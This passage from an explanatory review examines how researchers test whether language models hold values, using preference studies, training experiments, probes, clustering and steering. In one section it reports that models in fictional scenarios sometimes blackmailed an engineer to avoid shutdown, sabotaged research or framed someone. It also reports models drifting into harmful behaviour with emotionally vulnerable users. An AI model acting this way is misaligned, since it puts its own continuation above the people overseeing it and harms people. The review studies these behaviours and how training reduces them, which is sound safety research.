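A score above 0.5 means the model favours the heading overall. Because the dilemmas came from four forums, the researchers could check whether a preference in one appeared in the others. All three models put growth ahead of connection in every forum, though for DeepSeek the difference in the men's forum could have been due to chance. The strength of the preferences varied, though, with security winning more often and growth less often in the women's forum than in the career forum. About 92.5% of choices stayed the same when the researchers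 swapped the order of the options.

The direction of the preference therefore carries over better than its size. But the dilemmas might explain why connection keeps ranking below other values. People tend to ask strangers about a friendship when it has gone wrong, and anyone might advise leaving a friend who has lied for years, including a model that values friendship highly. To rule this out, researchers would need to include both good and bad friendships in the dilemmas and compare the model's advice with that of sensible people.

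### Training as an experiment

All these studies look for correlations, so a hidden cause such as general caution could explain any of their results. Researchers have more control when they train copies of a model on different examples and see which other behaviours change.

Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three such scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

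| Training examples | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| An AI resists similar temptations and explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. These examples contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptations. The model trained on them misbehaved least on a separate automated audit, where training on temptations like those in the test had not reduced misbehaviour.

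The same problem appeared outside the experiment, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on temptations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such temptations. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

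Being unlike the test does not by itself explain why some examples work better. When the researchers left out the final step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the conversations were of the same kind. But the training barely helped, and the model still gave in 19% of the time. Explaining the reasons in the examples of temptation also lowered the rate, from 15% to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues infer that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone.

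In another experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the AI in a sabotage scenario had a name other than Claude. So at least some of what safety training teaches seems to apply to the Claude persona rather than to everything the model can produce.

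Not all safety training carries over this well. Kutasov and colleagues report that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of chats without tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it wasn't enough when a model could use tools to act on its own, as in the blackmail story. When the researchers added tools to the training chats and varied the instructions, misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools didn't help with the users' requests.

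### A learned value or a learned response

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 conversations in which an AI tells parents not to read their children's diaries. The model may learn to care about privacy, or it may learn to say no when a parent mentions a diary. A new question about a diary can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same answer. The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if value) / P(result if response)

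If each explanation gives a 95% chance of the right answer about the new diary, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't help the developer choose between them. The summary of staff emails is a better test. If a model that cares about privacy has an 80% chance of leaving out the diagnosis, and a model with only the learned response has a 20% chance, then an omission multiplies the odds of the value over the learned response by four. Results in cases unlike the training examples are more informative because a response tied to those examples would not be expected to appear there.

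The same experiment could test whether certain values should be grouped together. If training on diaries also made the model more careful to ask for people's consent but didn't affect its thoroughness, that would be some reason to group privacy with consent. Unlike a correlation across conversations, this result wouldn't depend on which requests users sent.

A model can behave consistently across many settings without holding the value its behaviour suggests. A model that had learned never to reveal personal information would leave out the diagnosis and pass many other tests in medicine, banking and schools. The developer therefore needs cases in which the value calls for the opposite behaviour. If the employee asks to see what the company's files contain about his own health, a model that cares about his privacy should show him, while a model that has only learned to withhold personal information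 will refuse. A model that cares about privacy might also protect it in some settings but not in others, because it fails to notice that an email summary, for example, can threaten it. Before concluding that the model lacks the value, the developer should check whether it recognises the diagnosis as private.

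## Is there anything inside the model that matches the values found outside?

A student has seen a friend copy answers in an exam and asks a model whether to report him. The model suggests that she talk to him first and give him a chance to own up. A labelling model would probably record this as "loyalty", but the advice might also come from a habit of recommending a conversation before anything drastic. Instead of collecting more answers, researchers can look inside the model for a state that responds to loyalty and affects the advice. Representationalists would require such a state before counting loyalty as one of the model's values.

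### How researchers read and change activations

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every word or part of a word has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers build on. In the smallest model discussed here, each list has 2,048 numbers. Researchers can average these lists across a sentence and treat the sentence as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space.

A linear probe for loyalty computes

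score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until sentences about loyalty score above zero and neutral sentences score below it. The weights then define a direction, because the score rises as the activation moves along w. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, as they do with embeddings. A cosine of 0 means that the directions are perpendicular.

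Clustering needs no labelled sentences. The researcher runs k-means or a similar program on the activations alone and sees which sentences end up together.

As in the Othello studies, researchers test for cause by changing an activation while the model is working:

h′ = h + αd

Steering changes an activation from h to h + αd, where d is a direction and α is the strength of the change. If adding a loyalty direction makes the model more protective of the friend, and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, the loyalty direction affects the advice. A common way to find d is to average the activations for texts that express loyalty and subtract the average for neutral texts.

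### Six moral categories in small models

Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory. Each category had 40 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence had the moral content and the other was neutral but similar in topic and length. The models were small (1 to 7 billion parameters) and had been trained only to continue text. In the smallest model, every probe classified all its test sentences correctly in at least one layer. Each probe had only 16 test sentences, so the true accuracy could be as low as about 79%.

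The directions for the six moral categories had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26. An average near 1 would have suggested a single detector for anything moral, and one near 0 six unrelated detectors. Under the same procedure, six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, averaged only 0.013. The moral categories therefore share a component that the other concepts don't.

A poor choice of neutral sentences can create a common component by itself. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of a matched neutral sentence for each, the concepts' average cosine rose to 0.53. The moral component could also reflect emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal tend to be upsetting. The study didn't include the control that would separate the two.

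The directions showed no sign of the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations, but the test could not have detected one at the usual 0.05 threshold. Six categories can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have given a p-value of 0.10.

Recognising betrayal is also different from objecting to it, since a model needs to recognise betrayal to continue a crime story whether or not it favours loyalty. The same limit applies to the study's 15 kinds of dilemma, including conflicts between loyalty and fairness like the student's. About 12% of a typical dilemma's direction lay within the plane formed by its two moral categories, compared with 4% for pairs of categories it didn't involve. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the tension between the categories rather than a settled judgment. But the probes only separated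 descriptions of dilemmas from neutral text, so they can't show what the models would recommend.

### What clustering finds instead

Reblitz-Richardson then clustered the 7-billion-parameter model's activations for the moral sentences without using the labels. Adjusted mutual information measures how well the resulting groups match the six categories:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is the information the groups give about the categories, E is the amount expected by chance, and H is the amount a full match would give. Like the adjusted Rand index, the score is 1 for a full match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The highest score in any layer was 0.032.

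The groups weren't clear in their own right either. The silhouette score measures this for each item as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the item's average distance from its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.94 and b is 1.00, the score is 0.06. The average scores in the study were between 0.06 and 0.08, so a typical sentence was hardly closer to its own group than to the next one. The model doesn't seem to have sorted the sentences into some other tidy set of moral categories that the theory had missed.

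An appendix to *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* reports a larger test. The researchers used activations from Llama 3.1 8B to cluster 6,637 questions from ten domains, including immigration and medical ethics. They tried two to eight groups for each domain. Two groups gave the best silhouette score every time, though the scores were only 0.09 to 0.26. As mentioned earlier, these groups separated yes/no questions from open-ended ones. They also separated narrow factual questions from broad policy questions.

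Supervised probes did find values in the same model, with an average F1 score of 0.78, but on 1,255 climate questions rather than the ten clustered domains. The score should also be compared with a baseline, because a rule that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of questions that involve a value.

| Value | Questions that involve it | F1 of the probe | F1 of always answering "yes" |
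|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.4% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Technology and economics | 38.2% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Social justice | 27.6% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Ethics of the future | 49.3% | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The probes clearly beat the rule for three of the four values, but not for the fourth, accuracy. The rule would average 0.65, so the probes add less than their score of 0.78 suggests. They also detect whether a *question* involves social justice, as judged by a labelling model, which doesn't show what the probed model favours.

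Studying activations instead of text therefore doesn't remove the need for a predefined list. Clustering without labels mostly picked up the form of the question. The probes found values, but only ones that researchers had already named, drawing on Schwartz, Moral Foundations Theory and environmental ethics.

### A small difference can decide the answer

A defender of model values can reply that a value needn't be the largest difference between activations to be real. In this invented example, each activation has only two numbers:

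| Question about cheating | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, about a friend | 10 | 1 |
| Yes/no, about a stranger | 10 | −1 |
| Open-ended, about a friend | −10 | 1 |
| Open-ended, about a stranger | −10 | −1 |

With two groups, k-means separates the yes/no questions from the open-ended ones, because the first number accounts for 99% of the variation. But the model's tendency to recommend reporting the cheat might be

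tendency = 5 − 4 × second number

The tendency is then 1 for a friend and 9 for a stranger in every format, and the clusters would not capture the only number that affects the advice.

Real models have to keep track of grammar, topic and format in nearly every sentence, so it would be surprising if a value like loyalty produced the largest differences in their activations. The poor match between clusters and moral categories is therefore weak evidence against values in the model, but much stronger evidence against being able to discover them by clustering activations.

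A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's advice. In the same example, if the 4 in the formula were 0, a probe could still read the second number perfectly, but the model would give the same advice about friends and strangers.

A probe can also succeed by learning the answers itself. Each moral probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so it could fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this problem, in which the researcher gives words random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising, then checks how much better the probe does on the real task. Reblitz-Richardson tested the probes on separate sentences, which rules out plain memorisation of the training set.

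The moral probes' success on those test sentences can't show that the model represents anything beyond the words. The probes were already at least 94% accurate in the first layer of the smallest model, before most of the processing, so vocabulary may account for much of their success. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions. The method gave each word the same vector in every context and averaged these vectors over a story. The averages separated stories about one emotion from stories about eleven others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, even when the writer had been forbidden to name the emotion.

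### Steering towards a value

Steering is the obvious way to test whether a model uses the information. In a first attempt, Reblitz-Richardson removed a category's direction from the activations, which disrupted continuations about that category more than continuations about other categories. The result is preliminary because there was no comparison with removing random directions.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* compares two kinds of direction in a model's activations. Probe directions detect a value in a question. Contrast directions come from the difference between the model's activations under a prompt to emphasise the value and under a neutral prompt. The cosines between the two were only 0.01 to 0.09, so the direction that best detects social justice, for example, is almost perpendicular to the one for emphasising it.

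The researchers call the probe directions "causally inert", but their steering results are less clear. A judge model compared steered and unsteered answers, and the table shows how often it rated the steered answer as placing more emphasis on the target value and on the other values. If steering had no effect, both rates would be about 50%.

| Direction | 3B model: target / others | 8B model: target / others |
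|---|---|---|
| Probe | 55.5% / 49.7% | 49.8% / 49.7% |
| Contrast | 55.2% / 49.4% | 50.2% / 48.9% |
| Contrast, corrected for overlap | 56.8% / 42.9% | 52.9% / 48.9% |

On the smaller model, the probe directions worked about as well as the uncorrected contrast directions. On the larger one, neither had much effect. The two kinds of direction clearly differ, but the experiment doesn't show that only one of them affects behaviour.

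The correction in the last row deals with another problem. The contrast directions for different values overlapped heavily, mostly because they shared a component that the researchers describe as being opinionated. If loyalty and fairness have directions with a cosine of 0.8, one step towards loyalty is also 0.8 of a step towards fairness. Taking 2.78 steps along the loyalty direction and −2.22 along the fairness direction cancels this, since

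- movement towards loyalty = 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1.00
- movement towards fairness = 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0.00

Without such a correction, a researcher might conclude that steering had increased a model's concern for justice when it had mainly made the model more opinionated. Even with the correction, steering did no better than telling the model which value to emphasise. The gap between target and other values was 14.0 percentage points for steering and 16.9 for the instruction, a difference that could be due to chance.

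### Directions that work for the wrong reason

A direction can change a model's answers without representing the value it is named after. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 values based on Schwartz's refined theory. Each value had questions with two answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. Some methods averaged the differences between the model's activations for the two answers. Others searched for the vector that best made the model prefer the answer expressing the value.

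The researchers then checked whether the directions formed Schwartz's circle. They predicted that two of the 20 values k places apart on the circle would have a similarity of cos(k × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual similarities in one 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

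| Source of the directions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Average difference | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Average difference between more specific features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Search for a vector that changes the answer | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The averaging and search methods were about equally good at changing answers about the target value. With averaged directions, steering towards one value also tended to favour compatible values and suppress opposing ones, but the search methods didn't do this consistently. Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that the search finds shortcuts. For example, a vector might make the model prefer the loyal answer in these questions without affecting what it says about promises or betrayal.

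Successful steering is therefore weak evidence of a value unless related behaviour also changes. Schwartz's circle is a debatable standard for what counts as related, since a model's values could have a different structure. The circle may also come partly from the texts, because people often use one argument to support several neighbouring values. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single value label, the correlations fell, although the averaged directions still did better.

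The drop after instruction training matters because people mostly use models that have had it. If directions like these did represent values, the values in models that give advice would be less like Schwartz's than those in models that only continue text.

### A direction learned from the model's own choices

The labels for a probe can come from the model's choices instead of a list of values. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and a larger Qwen model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They used the choices to fit a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes, and then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the activations.

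On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics absent from the probe's training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a separate text encoder, which represents what the task is about but has no part in the choice, did worse. The model's activations therefore contain information about its preferences that the encoder did not capture.

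In Gemma, the direction also controlled the choice. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for the first task and subtracted it from those for the second. Raising the strength from −6% to +6% of an activation's typical size increased the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect. The method produced no comparable change in Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from one model. Other directions perpendicular to this one also predict the choices, and the researchers claim only that such a direction exists.

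How an answer scores on the direction depends on the character the model is playing. When Gemma played the ordinary assistant, its harmful answers scored 4.52 points lower than its harmless ones. When a prompt gave it an evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's gap shrank under the evil persona but didn't reverse. Steering also worked for every persona tested, moving the average probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%. So the personas seem to share some machinery for favouring one option over another, even though they favour different things. This sharing is limited, since a probe for Qwen's assistant predicted almost nothing about a version of Qwen trained to be a sadist.

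This method avoids a value list because it names no values and only gives each option a single score for how much the model favours it. "Talk to your friend first" could get the same high score because of loyalty, kindness or a dislike of conflict. A mere taste for maths problems over fiction would also raise an option's score. To find out what produced a score, a researcher would have to vary one consideration at a time, such as whether the cheat is a friend, and would need some idea of which considerations to try.

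### Whether a character trait is a value

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted *persona vectors*, which are directions inside a model that correspond to character traits such as evil and sycophancy. According to Gilg and colleagues, these vectors could both predict and steer a model's behaviour. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* reports that directions for broad personality traits had cosine similarities of up to 0.3 to 0.5 with one another, so steering one trait could easily change others.

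Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models answer questions in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. These averages differed most along a dimension that ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the usual helpful assistant. Nobody had specified that dimension in advance, so this comes closer to discovery than a probe does. But the researchers chose the roles, just as Ye and colleagues chose the prompts that made their subjects differ.

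Steering a model away from the assistant end of the axis made it more willing to take on other identities, and stronger steering often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical way. Lu and colleagues also found that models drifted away from the assistant end in some conversations, especially with emotionally vulnerable users, and could then behave harmfully. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced this behaviour. The axis clearly affects what the model does, but it combines character with style. Traits at the assistant end include "transparent" and "flexible", while those at the other end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". Transparency could be a value, but being dramatic is mostly a matter of style, and steering along the axis changes both.

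A trait direction can also represent a situation instead of a trait. The closest parallel comes from research on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where researchers derived emotion directions from stories about people with particular emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes how steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the method can't distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually accompany it, and that most of the steering results would be expected whether the directions represent emotions or situations.

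The same objection would apply to a loyalty direction derived from stories about loyal friends. Steering with it might make the model give loyalty more weight or treat any question as one about friends, and either could produce gentler advice to the student. A researcher could distinguish these effects by testing cases that involve loyalty but no friends, such as a promise to a former employer, and cases that involve friends but no loyalty, such as choosing a restaurant. If the direction represents loyalty, steering with it should change the model's answers only in the first kind of case. Removing it should make the model advise the student much as it would if the person who cheated were a stranger, without making the answer less polite.
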